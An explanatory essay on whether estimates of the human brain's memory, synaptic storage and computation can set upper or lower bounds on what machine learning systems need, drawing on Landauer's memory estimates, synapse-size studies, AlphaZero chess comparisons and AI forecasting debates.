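# Using human brain capacity to estimate what machine learning needs

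## What would it mean for a brain to set a bound on a machine?

Human brain capacity can mean how much information a person's brain stores, how much computation it does, or how much experience it learns from. Researchers have long used estimates of these quantities to judge what a machine would need to do what people do. The mathematician John von Neumann estimated how fast the brain processes information in 1958, and thirty years later the roboticist Hans Moravec used his own estimate to predict when machines would match human intelligence. In the 1980s, the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated that an adult remembers roughly a billion bits. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used several brain estimates in a forecast of AI progress known as "biological anchors".

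These estimates concern different resources, and the people who cite them draw different kinds of conclusion from them.

### Storage, data and computation

Storage is measured in bits. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely alternatives. Picking out one square of a chessboard takes six bits, because six halvings reduce 64 squares to one. In general, picking one of N equally likely alternatives takes log₂ N bits. A system's storage capacity is the most information it could hold, whether or not it holds that much.

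Much of the brain's storage is probably in its synapses. A synapse is a junction between two nerve cells, or neurons, and its strength can change with experience. When a neuron fires, a brief electrical pulse called a spike travels to its synapses and makes the neurons on the other side more or less likely to fire. Synapses roughly correspond to the parameters of an artificial neural network, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next.

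Training is the process that sets the parameters. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how this works for AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. The network starts with random parameters, and the program plays chess against itself. Each game ends with a result z, scored −1, 0 or +1. The network has predicted a result v for positions in that game, and training shifts the parameters slightly to shrink (z − v)². It also shifts them to bring the network's move choices closer to those produced by a longer search. After enough games the parameters stay fixed, and running the program only uses them.

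A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, learns from text in a similar way. It predicts the next token, a unit of text slightly shorter than an English word on average, and the training procedure corrects it. The number of tokens measures how much data the model has learned from.

Computation is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations done per second. To keep pace with a person, a system must run at a certain number of FLOP/s. Producing the system takes a total number of FLOP, called its training compute, which can be far larger than the number needed to use the system once. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of ResNet-152, a network that recognises what is in a photograph. It uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one image, and its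 training took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many.

### Enough, required, or likely

Suppose a brain does some task T with an amount R of one of these resources. The safest conclusion is that T does not require more than R, because at least one system does T with that amount. If R_min is the least amount with which any possible system could do T, then R_min ≤ R, so R is an upper bound on what T requires. This follows from the definition of a minimum, so if the figure for R is right, no discovery about brains or computers could overturn it.

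Applying the ceiling to computers requires assuming that a computer can do any cognitive task a brain can, and converting between units. Carlsmith makes this assumption, which some dispute, and explains the conversion with an analogy. Someone wants to build a brick bridge over a river and knows of only one similar bridge. If that bridge is brick, the builder can count its bricks. If it is steel, the builder has to work out how many bricks could replace the steel. Either way, the builder may learn that 100,000 bricks are enough without learning the minimum number needed.

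The brain does not show that every system needs at least R to do T, a much stronger conclusion that would make R a lower bound, or floor (R_min ≥ R). A floor must hold for every design, including those nobody has thought of, and the brain shows only that one design works. Carlsmith remarks that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than to show that it is "strictly required", and he finds this asymmetry throughout his subject.

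Lower bounds on what a machine needs do exist, but they come from the task. A machine that has to recite 1,000 random decimal digits from memory must store about 3,300 bits, since each digit carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) discusses a rougher bound of the same kind. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested that a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind on a 286, a 1982 computer chip. A critic replied that seeing in real time takes at least a few operations on every pixel of every video frame, which is already more than a 286 can do. Byrnes finds the reply plausible, and it doesn't rely on anything the brain does.

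Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and use most of its resources. The upper bound set by the brain would then be close to the minimum computation those tasks require, but Carlsmith did not investigate the idea. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) argues the opposite. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do in parallel what a chip can do in sequence. A fast sequential machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is not true in general, so some tasks that take neurons a lot of computation should take chips much less. Byrnes allows that chips may suit the brain's algorithms better or worse than neurons do, but he expects that leaving out functions such as smell would save little, perhaps a factor of two.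 None of these positions rests on a proof, so a brain estimate can't yet be treated as the minimum a machine needs.

Forecasters usually want to make a different claim, that the systems we know how to build will need about R. This makes R an anchor, meaning a best guess with no proof that it is a ceiling or a floor. Present methods can never need less than R_min, but they may need far more or far less than R. An anchor therefore depends on assumptions about engineering as well as facts about the brain.

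Yudkowsky attacks those premises with an analogy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy in such different ways. He argues that they use computation in ways just as different, and that the comparison looks better for computation only because we don't know the details. The 20-watt figure does prove that a physical system can think like a person on that much power, but it fails as an anchor. It is less clear that computation fails as badly, because the task itself requires some amount of computation and doesn't require energy as directly. Anyone who uses computation as an anchor still has to argue that it works.

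One such argument appears in *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the physical limits of computing. If brains are already close to the best that physics allows, then any economical AI must be brain-like, and we should be able to predict its use of computation and data from the brain's. This would justify using the brain as an anchor only if the premise is true, and Yudkowsky thinks it is plainly false. Karnofsky (2021), in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, makes a more modest claim about Cotra's forecast. He concedes that it "acts as if" developers will build advanced AI by brute trial and error, with computing power as the only serious obstacle, and he expects neither to be true. He still values the forecast because it helps him estimate the date by which he would be surprised if such AI did not exist. His "bounding" is therefore a judgement about probabilities,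 and looser than a ceiling in the sense above. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later retrospective, says the forecast's headline date in the 2050s is no longer plausible.

### Conditions for a sound ceiling

The existence proof is valid, but a particular brain estimate may still fail to be one. It has to meet four conditions:

- the brain and the machine do the same task
- the estimate and the machine's requirement measure the same resource
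- the estimate counts every input, including what the brain inherits
- the estimate carries a stated allowance for not having the brain's algorithm.

A brain's total is an upper bound only for tasks that a brain does. The bound is generous for a machine that only has to reason, because a brain also sees, walks and smells. Carlsmith says explicitly that his estimates cover a generic human brain, not a "superbrain" ready to match the best human performance at everything at once. A model that has to answer questions in medicine, law and eighty languages is closer to the superbrain, so one person's memory does not bound what it must store.

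The number of synapses in a brain can differ greatly from the number of bits it stores. Byrnes guessed that an adult's 100 trillion synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or one bit per thousand synapses. He later raised this limit to about a trillion bits, after a reader reminded him of people who have memorised thousands of books, and admitted that he had been careless about the difference between stored information and storage capacity. He gave the example of a language model with 100 billion random parameters that trains on a single token. It has enormous capacity but almost no useful content, so a limit on what a system has learned does not limit its capacity.

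More of one resource can also make up for less of another. Carlsmith mentions Eugene Izhikevich, who built a large brain simulation but lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store its synaptic weights. He instead had the program regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step, which used more computation but less memory. The brain's storage, FLOP/s and experience are sufficient in combination for what it does, so a machine with less of one may need more of another than the brain does.

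Inherited inputs are the easiest to overlook. The number of words a child learns to talk from sets an upper limit on the data another language learner needs, but only if that learner starts where the child starts. The child also sees and handles the things people talk about, and is born with a brain shaped by evolution. A learner's prior is whatever it brings to its data, such as innate structure in a brain or architecture in a network. Without a prior, the words alone may not be enough to learn anything.

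The last condition is know-how. Carlsmith attaches it to nearly all his conclusions, saying that a given FLOP/s would be enough with the right software, "which may be very hard to create". Byrnes uses a video game console to illustrate how much extra computing power might be needed to make up for missing know-how. The Super Nintendo, released in 1990, generally ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to imitate it perfectly on an ordinary computer struggled to reach full speed at 3 gigahertz, a thousand times faster. Programs that settled for a good imitation had managed on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s. So although 3 megahertz was enough to run the games on the console itself, imitations needed between eight and a thousand times as much, depending on how closely they copied the hardware.

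### Superhuman chess and the brain of a bee

Treating the human brain as a lower bound on what a machine needs would have given the wrong answer for chess. In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Christiano said that playing chess much better than a human takes "a brain very much smaller than an insect brain". People once thought chess drew on the whole of a player's intelligence, so it would have been natural to suppose that a machine needed something on the scale of a human brain to play it well.

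Byrnes guessed that superhuman AlphaZero-style chess takes a network of under 50 million parameters, and compared this with a honey bee's roughly one million neurons and one billion synapses. *Insect-Inspired Navigation Algorithm for an Aerial Agent Using Satellite Imagery* gives the same round figures for the bee. His guess about the network was sound, since *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) puts AlphaZero's networks at 27.6 million parameters. AlphaZero used these networks to play 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program of the time, and lost none.

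So the bee has about 36 synapses for each of AlphaZero's parameters, and a human player has more than three million. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps the brain of a fruit fly and reports 139,255 neurons and around 130 million synapses, which is fewer than five synapses for each parameter. "Very much smaller" therefore fits the comparison with a bee but is a stretch for a fly. The result is still decisive against treating the human brain as a floor, on any reasonable view of how many parameters a synapse is worth.

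Parameters are only one resource, however. AlphaZero also searches as it plays, running its network on about 80,000 positions a second. For each position, the network applies nearly every parameter at each of the 64 squares, with one multiplication and one addition each time. That makes about 3.5 billion FLOP per position, or about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is within the range Carlsmith considers plausible for an entire human brain. A bee has about a hundred-thousandth as many synapses as a person, so AlphaZero at full strength is larger than an insect brain when measured in FLOP/s.

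A machine can play chess well with much less computation. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, AlphaZero searched only 400 simulated lines of play per move and earned a rating of 2470. Their own network, with 270 million parameters and no search, earned 2299, and it played at grandmaster level in fast online games against people. Evaluating 400 positions takes about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP. Spread over a minute, that is hundreds of times below the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain, so the brain does not set a lower bound for chess in FLOP/s either. Search does improve play, since AlphaZero's rating fell to 1992 when it skipped the search and played the move to which its network gave the highest value.

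The comparison reverses for data. AlphaZero's networks trained on 44 million games. A person playing one game an hour for sixteen hours a day would need about 7,500 years to play that many. Human masters need far less practice than that, so an estimate based on them would have been far too low for DeepMind's method.

Christiano thought that science clearly makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but that it was unclear how much better. He did not offer chess as typical of what people do with their brains. A model with 27.6 million parameters can win at chess, so the brain's 100 trillion synapses are a very loose upper bound on what the game requires. They could be a much tighter bound for science, but we can't tell from the chess result.

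## How much information do people remember?

Most human work, unlike chess, requires a great deal of knowledge about the world, and a machine that takes over the work must get that knowledge from somewhere. In 1986 Thomas Landauer, then at Bell Communications Research, a telephone laboratory, tried to measure how much knowledge an adult has. His paper, *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimates what he called functional information, which is the information a person must have retained to perform as they did on a memory test. His estimate was about a billion bits (10⁹), or 125 megabytes.

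Estimates before Landauer's started from the brain's hardware. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988), the article that popularised Landauer's result, gives two examples. Von Neumann counted the nerve impulses in a lifetime and reached 10²⁰ bits. Others counted synapses, which they put at between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵, and allowed a few bits for each. Landauer's method did not depend on the hardware. Merkle compares it to testing a telephone line. Memory carries information from the past to the future, and a researcher can measure what goes in and what comes out without knowing how memory works.

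### From test scores to bits

Landauer analysed experiments, some of them his own, in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words and short passages of music. They were then tested minutes to days later. Many of the tests were true/false or multiple choice, so that even a vague memory could help.

People can also get answers right without remembering anything, and Landauer had to subtract those. Smith (2006), in *Information content of human intelligence and life*, describes how he did so for reading. People who had never seen a passage guessed 48% of the words missing from it. People who had read the whole passage beforehand got 63%. Information that doubles someone's chance of naming the right word is worth one bit, so Landauer took the logarithm of the ratio:

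log₂(63/48) ≈ 0.4 bits per word.

His readers covered about three words a second, which gives 1.2 bits per second.

Pictures need a different calculation because there is no sentence to guess from. According to *Humans store ∼ 1.5 megabytes during language acquisition*, Landauer imagined that memory stores each picture as a random code. Suppose someone has seen N pictures and memory holds a code of b bits for each. The person then sees an old picture beside a new one and picks the one whose code is in memory. The old picture always matches. The new one matches by accident with probability 1 − (1 − 2⁻ᵇ)ᴺ, in which case the person has to guess and is wrong half the time. We can therefore calculate b from N and the error rate.

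The psychologist Lionel Standing describes a 1967 experiment in which Roger Shepard showed people 612 pictures for about six seconds each. When they then saw pairs of one old and one new picture, they picked the old one 98% of the time. An error rate of 2% means that about 4% of the new pictures matched a remembered one by accident, which requires codes of nearly 14 bits. Over six seconds, that is 2.3 bits per second, the same rate that Smith reports for Landauer's work on pictures. In a later experiment with 2,560 photographs, people scored about 90%, which implies 13.5 bits per picture. The bits per picture barely changed with four times as many pictures, so the random code is a reasonable model, at least over this range.

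In Landauer's data, people remembered about one to three bits per second, and the rate for pictures was almost twice the rate for reading. Merkle understated this variation when he wrote that people remembered "very nearly two bits per second" whether the material was visual, verbal or musical. Agreement within a factor of three is still impressive for such different materials.

Smith also points out that Landauer's method for the reading figure can underestimate people's uncertainty about missing words. Suppose people can deduce half of the missing words with certainty and must choose among 64 equally likely candidates for each of the rest. They will score about 50%, which Landauer's method treats as one bit of uncertainty per word. The true average is three bits, because each hard word carries six. Smith raised the reading rate to about 6 bits per second using experiments in which people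 bet money on the next letter of a text, a better way to measure how predictable English is. His correction is a rough rescaling, with a guess added for the length of the harder words, and he ran no new memory test, but it suggests that Landauer's reading figure is too low, perhaps by a factor of five.

### From seconds to a lifetime

Someone awake for 16 hours a day over 70 years is awake for about 1.47 billion seconds. At two bits per second, that person takes in 2.9 × 10⁹ bits, or about 370 megabytes. Merkle's "few hundred megabytes" comes from this calculation, which assumes that people forget nothing after the test.

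Landauer did allow for forgetting. He estimated that people lose about a billionth of what they have stored every second. If r is the rate of intake, λ the rate of loss and T the time spent learning, the amount left in memory is

M = (r/λ)(1 − e^(−λT)).

The table applies this formula to four rates of intake, counting both learning and loss over waking seconds only.

| Rate of intake | Total without forgetting | Total with forgetting |
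|---|---|---|
| 1.2 bits/s (Landauer, reading) | 1.8 × 10⁹ bits | 0.9 × 10⁹ bits |
| 2 bits/s (Merkle's round figure) | 2.9 × 10⁹ bits | 1.5 × 10⁹ bits |
| 2.3 bits/s (Landauer, pictures) | 3.4 × 10⁹ bits | 1.8 × 10⁹ bits |
| 6 bits/s (Smith's corrected reading rate) | 8.8 × 10⁹ bits | 4.6 × 10⁹ bits |

Forgetting roughly halves each total. It also makes memory level off, since M can never exceed r/λ. At two bits per second, the limit is two billion bits, however long the person lives.

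Landauer was rightly uneasy about the loss rate. Forgetting is usually fast at first and then slows, so a single rate fitted to short delays will be too high for old memories. The intake rate is probably too high as well, because the people in these experiments were paying attention to new material, which few people do for sixteen hours a day. Someone driving a familiar road to work probably stores much less than two bits per second. These errors have opposite effects on the estimate and nobody knows their sizes, so the result is good to a factor of ten at best, and Merkle says much the same.

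### What an adult has to know

Landauer also estimated how much information adults need for what they can already do. In one case, he used a dictionary to estimate how many words Stanford students knew, and calculated that specifying the sound of each word would take 30 to 50 bits. Mollica and Piantadosi report that all his methods gave totals of around 10⁹ bits. The sounds of words can account for only a small part of that, since even 100,000 words at 50 bits each come to five million bits. Nearly all the rest must be knowledge of what the words refer to, along with faces, places and events.

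Mollica and Piantadosi made a more detailed estimate for language alone. They measure what a learner gains as the reduction in uncertainty, in bits. They assume a vocabulary of 40,000 words and idioms. Learning the form of each one takes about 10 bits, or 400,000 in all. They represent each word's meaning as a small region in a 300-dimensional space of possible meanings. Using a database of related words, they estimate that finding the region takes about one bit per dimension, or 12 million bits for the whole vocabulary. Knowing how common each word is adds 80,000 bits, and the sounds and grammar of English add about 700 bits each. The total is 12.5 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes, within a range of 0.8 million to 41 million bits.

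Almost all of this depends on the 300 dimensions, which are a modelling choice. The low estimate for meanings assumes instead that children are born with 40,000 concepts and only have to learn which word goes with which concept. There are 40,000! (40,000 factorial) ways to pair them, so learning the right pairing takes log₂(40,000!), or about 554,000 bits, roughly a twentieth of the main estimate.

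The language total is about 1% of Landauer's, but the two are compatible. The language total includes knowing what an accordion is, while Landauer also tried to count memories such as who played one at a cousin's wedding. The rates are compatible too. Mollica and Piantadosi's learner gains about 1,900 bits of language a day for eighteen years, which would take only sixteen minutes a day at Landauer's two bits per second.

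### Memory or capacity?

The lecture slides *Long-Term Memory* cite Landauer's 1986 paper for a capacity of 10¹² to 10¹⁵ bits, far more than the billion bits he estimated. The error probably comes from confusing how much people remember with how much hardware the brain has. Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts so flexibly because the brain has far more hardware than the facts require. Multiplying his billion bits by a ratio of hardware to information of a thousand to a million gives exactly the range on the slides.

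A set of course notes, *A1 Readings Pt. 1 Lesk* (2005), gives a similar ratio. The notes discuss *How Much Information Is There In the World?*, in which Lesk used Landauer's work to estimate the total memory of everyone alive. They put Landauer's figure at 200 megabytes per person, somewhat above his billion bits, and attribute to him a ratio of 1,000 to 100,000 neurons per bit. That ratio can't be right as stated, because a billion bits at 1,000 neurons each would take a trillion neurons, about ten times as many as a brain has. It makes sense only for something more numerous, such as synapses.

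The computer scientist Lawrence Hunter (1988), Landauer's best-known critic, began *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* by calling the estimate "deeply flawed". Landauer (1988) replied in *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* that he had estimated how much people do remember and made no claim about how much they could.

Landauer was right about his own evidence on this point, because he tested ordinary people doing ordinary reading and looking, and nothing in their scores shows that they were near a limit. Smith adds that the brain may encode what it keeps very inefficiently, using ten physical bits for each useful one, and that Landauer's experiments could not have detected this.

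The defence limits how others can use the number. In 1988, Merkle concluded from the number that people could build a device with human abilities using "little more hardware than we now have", if only they knew how to organise it. An estimate of what people remember can't support that conclusion, because it leaves out the hardware for learning, retrieving and thinking.

### Newer measurements

*Visual Long-Term Memory Has a Massive Storage Capacity for Object Details*, published by Timothy Brady and colleagues in 2008, describes a harder version of the picture test. People looked at pictures of 2,500 objects over five and a half hours. They were then shown an old picture beside a new one and tried to pick the one they had seen. They were right 92% of the time when the new picture showed a different kind of object, 88% when it showed another object of the same kind, and 87% when it showed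 the same object in a different state or pose.

Under Landauer's random-code model, the 92% accuracy implies that people remembered 13.8 bits per picture, near the top of his range of 10 to 14. The tests with more similar pictures show that they remembered more. Telling a picture from another of the same kind of object 88% of the time required about two more bits, and the 87% accuracy for an object's state or pose implies roughly another two. The total is nearly 18 bits per picture. Averaged over the whole session, the results imply between 1.7 and 2.2 bits per second, which is close to Landauer's estimate, although the test came too soon to show what people would remember for years.

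The estimate rose by the extra four bits because the questions were harder; the people and their memories were the same in every comparison. Recognition tests of functional information can therefore give only a minimum for how much someone remembers, and a harder test may always reveal more.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people take in information and act on it at about 10 bits per second. A fast typist manages two words a second. At five characters per word and about one bit per character, because English is predictable, that is 10 bits per second. Memory competitions give similar rates. One champion studied binary digits for five minutes and correctly recalled 1,467, a rate of about 5 bits per second. Another memorised the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds. A pack has 52! possible orders, or about 2²²⁶, so its order holds about 226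 bits, and the rate was about 18 bits per second.

Landauer's finding that his subjects kept about two bits per second is consistent with people taking in about 10 bits per second at their best. Zheng and Meister also use their figure to set an upper limit on a lifetime's learning. Someone who took in 10 bits per second for a hundred years without sleeping, which nobody could do, would acquire about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or just under 4 gigabytes, which is thirty times Landauer's total.

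### People with exceptional memories

If a few people can remember thousands of times more than others, ordinary test scores are a poor guide to how much a brain can retain. But most of the famous feats involve less information than they seem to. Rajan Mahadevan recited 31,811 digits of π from memory, or about 106,000 bits. Smith calculates that he took in between 0.6 and 2.2 bits per second when he learned tables of random digits, no faster than Landauer's subjects did when looking at pictures. His task was harder, though, because he had to reproduce every digit.

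Smith also describes the Shass Pollak, a group of mostly Polish Jews who knew the Babylonian Talmud so well that they could name the word at a given place on a given page. The standard edition has 5,422 pages. Even at a generous 1,000 words per page and five bits per word, that is 27 million bits, less than 3% of Landauer's total. The American savant Kim Peek reportedly knew thousands of books by heart. At the same five bits per word, ten thousand books of 100,000 words each would hold five billion bits, several times Landauer's estimate. At Zheng and Meister's limit of 10 bits per second, absorbing them would take 24 years of sixteen-hour days. If Peek really knew that many books word for word, he either spent a large part of his life on them or absorbed information faster than that limit.

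Only one case suggests a much larger memory. A woman known as Elizabeth reportedly looked at a pattern of random dots with one eye and, hours or days later, combined it from memory with a second pattern shown to the other eye. Neither pattern contains a visible shape, but together they produce one that appears in depth. In the most extreme version, each pattern had a million dots. Smith calculates that if she could have stored such patterns throughout her life, at 10 bits per dot, her memory would have held about 10¹³ bits. But he points out that this estimate may be too high, because the hidden shapes were simple, such as a letter T, and 1% of the dots might have been enough to see them.

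Zheng and Meister doubt that it happened. The brain combines signals from the two eyes at a very early stage of vision, so Elizabeth would have had to feed a remembered image back into that stage. They know of no later study that supports the claim, and point out that people with such memories ought to win every memory contest. One unrepeated case is too little evidence to raise the estimate ten-thousandfold. The better-supported feats suggest that an extraordinary person might remember ten times Landauer's figure.

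### Skills and perception

Landauer's subjects answered questions about things they had read, seen or heard. Merkle notes that Landauer never measured the rate at which someone learns to ride a bicycle. None of the later studies measured it either. A cyclist has learned how to respond to each way the bicycle can tip, but can't convey that knowledge by answering true/false questions, so it may take few bits or many.

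The same problem arises for perceptual learning, the gradual tuning of sight and hearing by experience. Someone might learn a great deal from the millions of images that reach the eye without being able to recall any of them. Zheng and Meister reply by citing a well-known experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' visual systems adapted to a world in which edges covered only about 40 degrees of orientation instead of 360. Even if the kittens learned this perfectly, they gained only log₂(360/40), or about three bits. Zheng and Meister argue that other regularities of natural scenes take just as few bits to learn, because they are much the same in every part of the visual field.

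The example shows that a large change in the brain's wiring can carry very little information, but not all perceptual learning need be like that. A radiologist who can spot a faint tumour has learned something more detailed than the distribution of edges, and nobody has measured how much information that involves.

An experimenter can estimate how much information people have stored by sampling from it, even when each answer conveys little. In Brady's experiment, each choice between two pictures conveyed at most one bit, yet the pattern of choices implied that people had stored 14 to 18 bits about each picture. With well-chosen examples, an experimenter could estimate the information in a perceptual skill the same way. Zheng and Meister therefore go too far when they argue that, because behaviour can't reveal information faster than 10 bits per second, nobody could directly test whether a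 brain takes it in faster.

Landauer's loss rate may also overstate forgetting, because it treats stored bits as separate things that disappear one by one. *Graceful forgetting* (de Cheveigné, 2025) proposes that memory works like a running set of statistics, which the brain keeps summarising and compressing to make room for new experience. If so, a person who fails a test on a particular meal or conversation may still retain its contribution to a general impression, even though Landauer's rate would count the memory as gone.

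### What a billion bits can bound

A machine that has to pass the same memory tests as a person needs the same information. It can't tell which of two pictures that person saw last week unless the answer is recorded somewhere it can access. As with the random digits in the previous section, this requirement comes from the task, so it holds for every design. Functional information is therefore a lower bound on the information a machine needs to know everything one particular adult knows, and Landauer's billion bits is a rough estimate of that bound.

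The machine does not have to keep all of this in its own memory, since it could use a database or a library instead. It may also need to remember less than the person did. A short program can compute the digits of π that Mahadevan spent months or years learning. Landauer's correction for guessing also depends on how well the guesser can guess. A machine that could fill in 60% of the missing words from context would need to remember very little of the passage to reach 63%. Few people want a machine to know one person's life, and a machine that only has to do someone's job can do without most of that person's memories, though it may need many facts that the person would have looked up.

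*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* raises this requirement when it discusses the 286 chip, which can address only 16 megabytes of memory. Byrnes has a hunch that this is too little to hold the knowledge a machine would need to do what people do. Sixteen megabytes is about ten times Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate of what people remember about language, and about an eighth of Landauer's estimate of everything they remember. So the hunch is plausible for a machine that has to keep all of an adult's knowledge in memory, but much less plausible for one that can read from a disk.

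Zheng and Meister's limit is a better candidate for an upper bound than Landauer's figure, because Landauer's tests leave out skills and may miss some of what people know. Zheng and Meister add 0.8 gigabytes for everything in the genome to the 4 gigabytes of lifetime learning, and get about 5 gigabytes for all the information that could have shaped a brain. If their figure of 10 bits per second is right, a machine could in principle start from a description no longer than about 5 gigabytes.

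None of these figures shows how large a network must be to learn the information. Zheng and Meister estimate that a brain's synapses could hold 50 terabytes, ten thousand times their limit on what it ever needs to represent, and they suggest that the surplus leaves room for inefficient ways of learning and storing. An estimate of the brain's size based on its contents would therefore be too low by at least that factor. Artificial networks may need a similar surplus or a much smaller one. Home computers had disks of more than 125 megabytes by the early 1990s, but nobody knew how to make them learn what an adult knows, so storage alone was not the obstacle.

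## How much can the brain's synapses store, and are they like parameters?

Estimates that a brain could hold tens of terabytes come from multiplying its roughly 10¹⁴ synapses by the number of bits each can store. The best-known figure, 4.7 bits per synapse, comes from rat brain tissue. If it holds for people, the brain could store several hundred thousand times the billion bits that Landauer thought an adult remembers. Researchers have since measured how much artificial networks can memorise, so we can convert both figures into parameters.

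### The size of a synapse

Many synapses sit on spines, small knobs on the branches (dendrites) through which a neuron receives signals. Spines with larger heads have stronger synapses, so researchers can estimate a synapse's strength from the volume of its spine head. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) used electron microscope images to reconstruct a block of a rat's hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories. The block was six thousandths of a millimetre wide and contained 287 complete spines. The largest spine head had about 60 times the volume of the smallest.

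That range does not show how many bits a synapse can store. If two synapses with the same history could end up with very different sizes, we could tell little about a synapse's history from its size. Bartol and colleagues found natural examples of synapses with the same history, where one axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's spikes, had made two synapses on the same dendrite. They found ten such pairs in the block and used seven more from two other rats. The heads in each pair were almost the same size, with a median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.083. When the two synapses were on different dendrites, it was 0.39.

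The team then worked out how many strengths they could tell apart. They treated each strength as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8.3% of its mean, and spaced the curves so that an ideal observer would classify a synapse correctly 69% of the time. This makes each strength about 1.17 times the one below it. The number of steps needed to cover a sixtyfold range is

log 60 / log 1.17 ≈ 26,

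and log₂ 26 is about 4.7 bits. A stricter threshold of 76% gives 23 strengths and 4.5 bits, so the choice of threshold matters little.

The size of the largest spine matters much more. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the block in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* and showed that adding one unusually large spine from an earlier study raised the old method's count from 26 strengths to 39, because that method fills the whole range with steps, even at sizes no spine has. Their new method sorts the spines by volume and starts a new bin whenever the next spine differs from the first in the bin by more than the typical mismatch within a pair. This gives 24 bins, and the unusually large spine adds only one.

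If spines were spread evenly over the 24 bins, each would carry log₂ 24, or 4.59 bits. Some bins are fuller than others, so the team calculated the Shannon entropy, Σ p log₂(1/p), where p is the share of spines in each bin, and got 4.1 bits with a standard error of 0.39. They also reported a typical mismatch of 0.12 instead of 0.083, probably because they divided by N − 1 instead of N when calculating the standard deviation. For a pair, that multiplies the result by √2, which turns 0.083 into 0.117.

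### From a block of tissue to a human brain

At 4.7 bits each, 10¹⁴ synapses could store 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 59 terabytes. That is 470,000 times Landauer's estimate of a billion bits. The revised figure of 4.1 bits per synapse gives 51 terabytes, or 410,000 times Landauer's estimate.

Both totals assume that a few hundred spines from one region of a rat's brain represent every synapse in a human brain. Karbowski and Urban collected spine sizes from several mammals and brain regions, including human cortex, in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* (2023). They estimated two to three bits per spine from volume or surface area, and four to five from length. Species is not the only reason for the lower figures, because they also made a different assumption about the smallest meaningful difference in size. Two to three bits per synapse would give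 25 to 37 terabytes, which hardly affects the comparison with Landauer.

The multiplication also assumes that each synapse stores something different. The pairs in the rat tissue are a counterexample, because two synapses that always take the same value store 4.7 bits between them, not 9.4. Exact duplicates may be rare, but synapses with similar histories will also share some information. A theoretical study, *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, gives another reason for caution. In its models of large networks that keep learning new patterns while forgetting old ones, the information stored per synapse falls as the number of synapses grows.

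But the brain can also store information in which neurons it connects, because it grows and removes synapses. In *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia*, Knoblauch, Körner and colleagues (2014) found that in their model this rewiring could store much more per synapse than changes in strength. If each neuron connects to one in ten of the neurons it could reach, and every pattern of connections is equally likely, the pattern carries about 4.7 bits per synapse, about the same as the strengths. So 59 terabytes is a rough estimate of capacity, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

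### Why would a brain need so much capacity?

Landauer's figure is a minimum for what people remember, so the gap between memory and synaptic capacity may be smaller. But even by Zheng and Meister's limit on lifetime learning, synapses can store some 15,000 times more than anyone could learn. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* and the discussion below it suggest several reasons for the gap, mostly as conjectures.

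Synapses are noisy and often fail to respond when a spike arrives. If a synapse responds one time in ten, Bartol and colleagues calculate that reducing the randomness to 8.3% by averaging takes about 1,300 spikes, or 22 minutes at one spike per second. A brain that has to react within a second can't wait that long, but it could get the same precision by sending one spike to each of 1,300 synapses that hold the same value. These copies would also protect a memory when neurons die.

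Another possible reason is that the brain can't reuse what it learns in one place elsewhere as easily as a computer can. An image-recognition network can use the same few parameters to detect edges in every part of a picture. The visual cortex has hundreds of thousands of small columns, each handling its own patch of the scene, and Byrnes thinks each has to learn to detect edges separately. This would cause enormous duplication, but the visual cortex is only 18% of the neocortex, the folded outer part of the brain. Even if the visual cortex's synapses stored nothing, the neocortex would lose less than a fifth of its capacity, so the duplication explains very little of the gap.

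A more general explanation is that synapses calculate as well as store. A computer can fetch the same stored number for many calculations, but a synapse applies its stored strength only to the signals that pass through it. If a thousand different calculations depend on the same fact, the brain may therefore need a thousand synapses to hold it.

Finally, spare capacity may make learning easier. Engineers often get better results by training a large network and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start. Byrnes suggests that a learner needs room to keep track of a huge number of unlikely hypotheses until there is enough evidence to tell which few are worth keeping.

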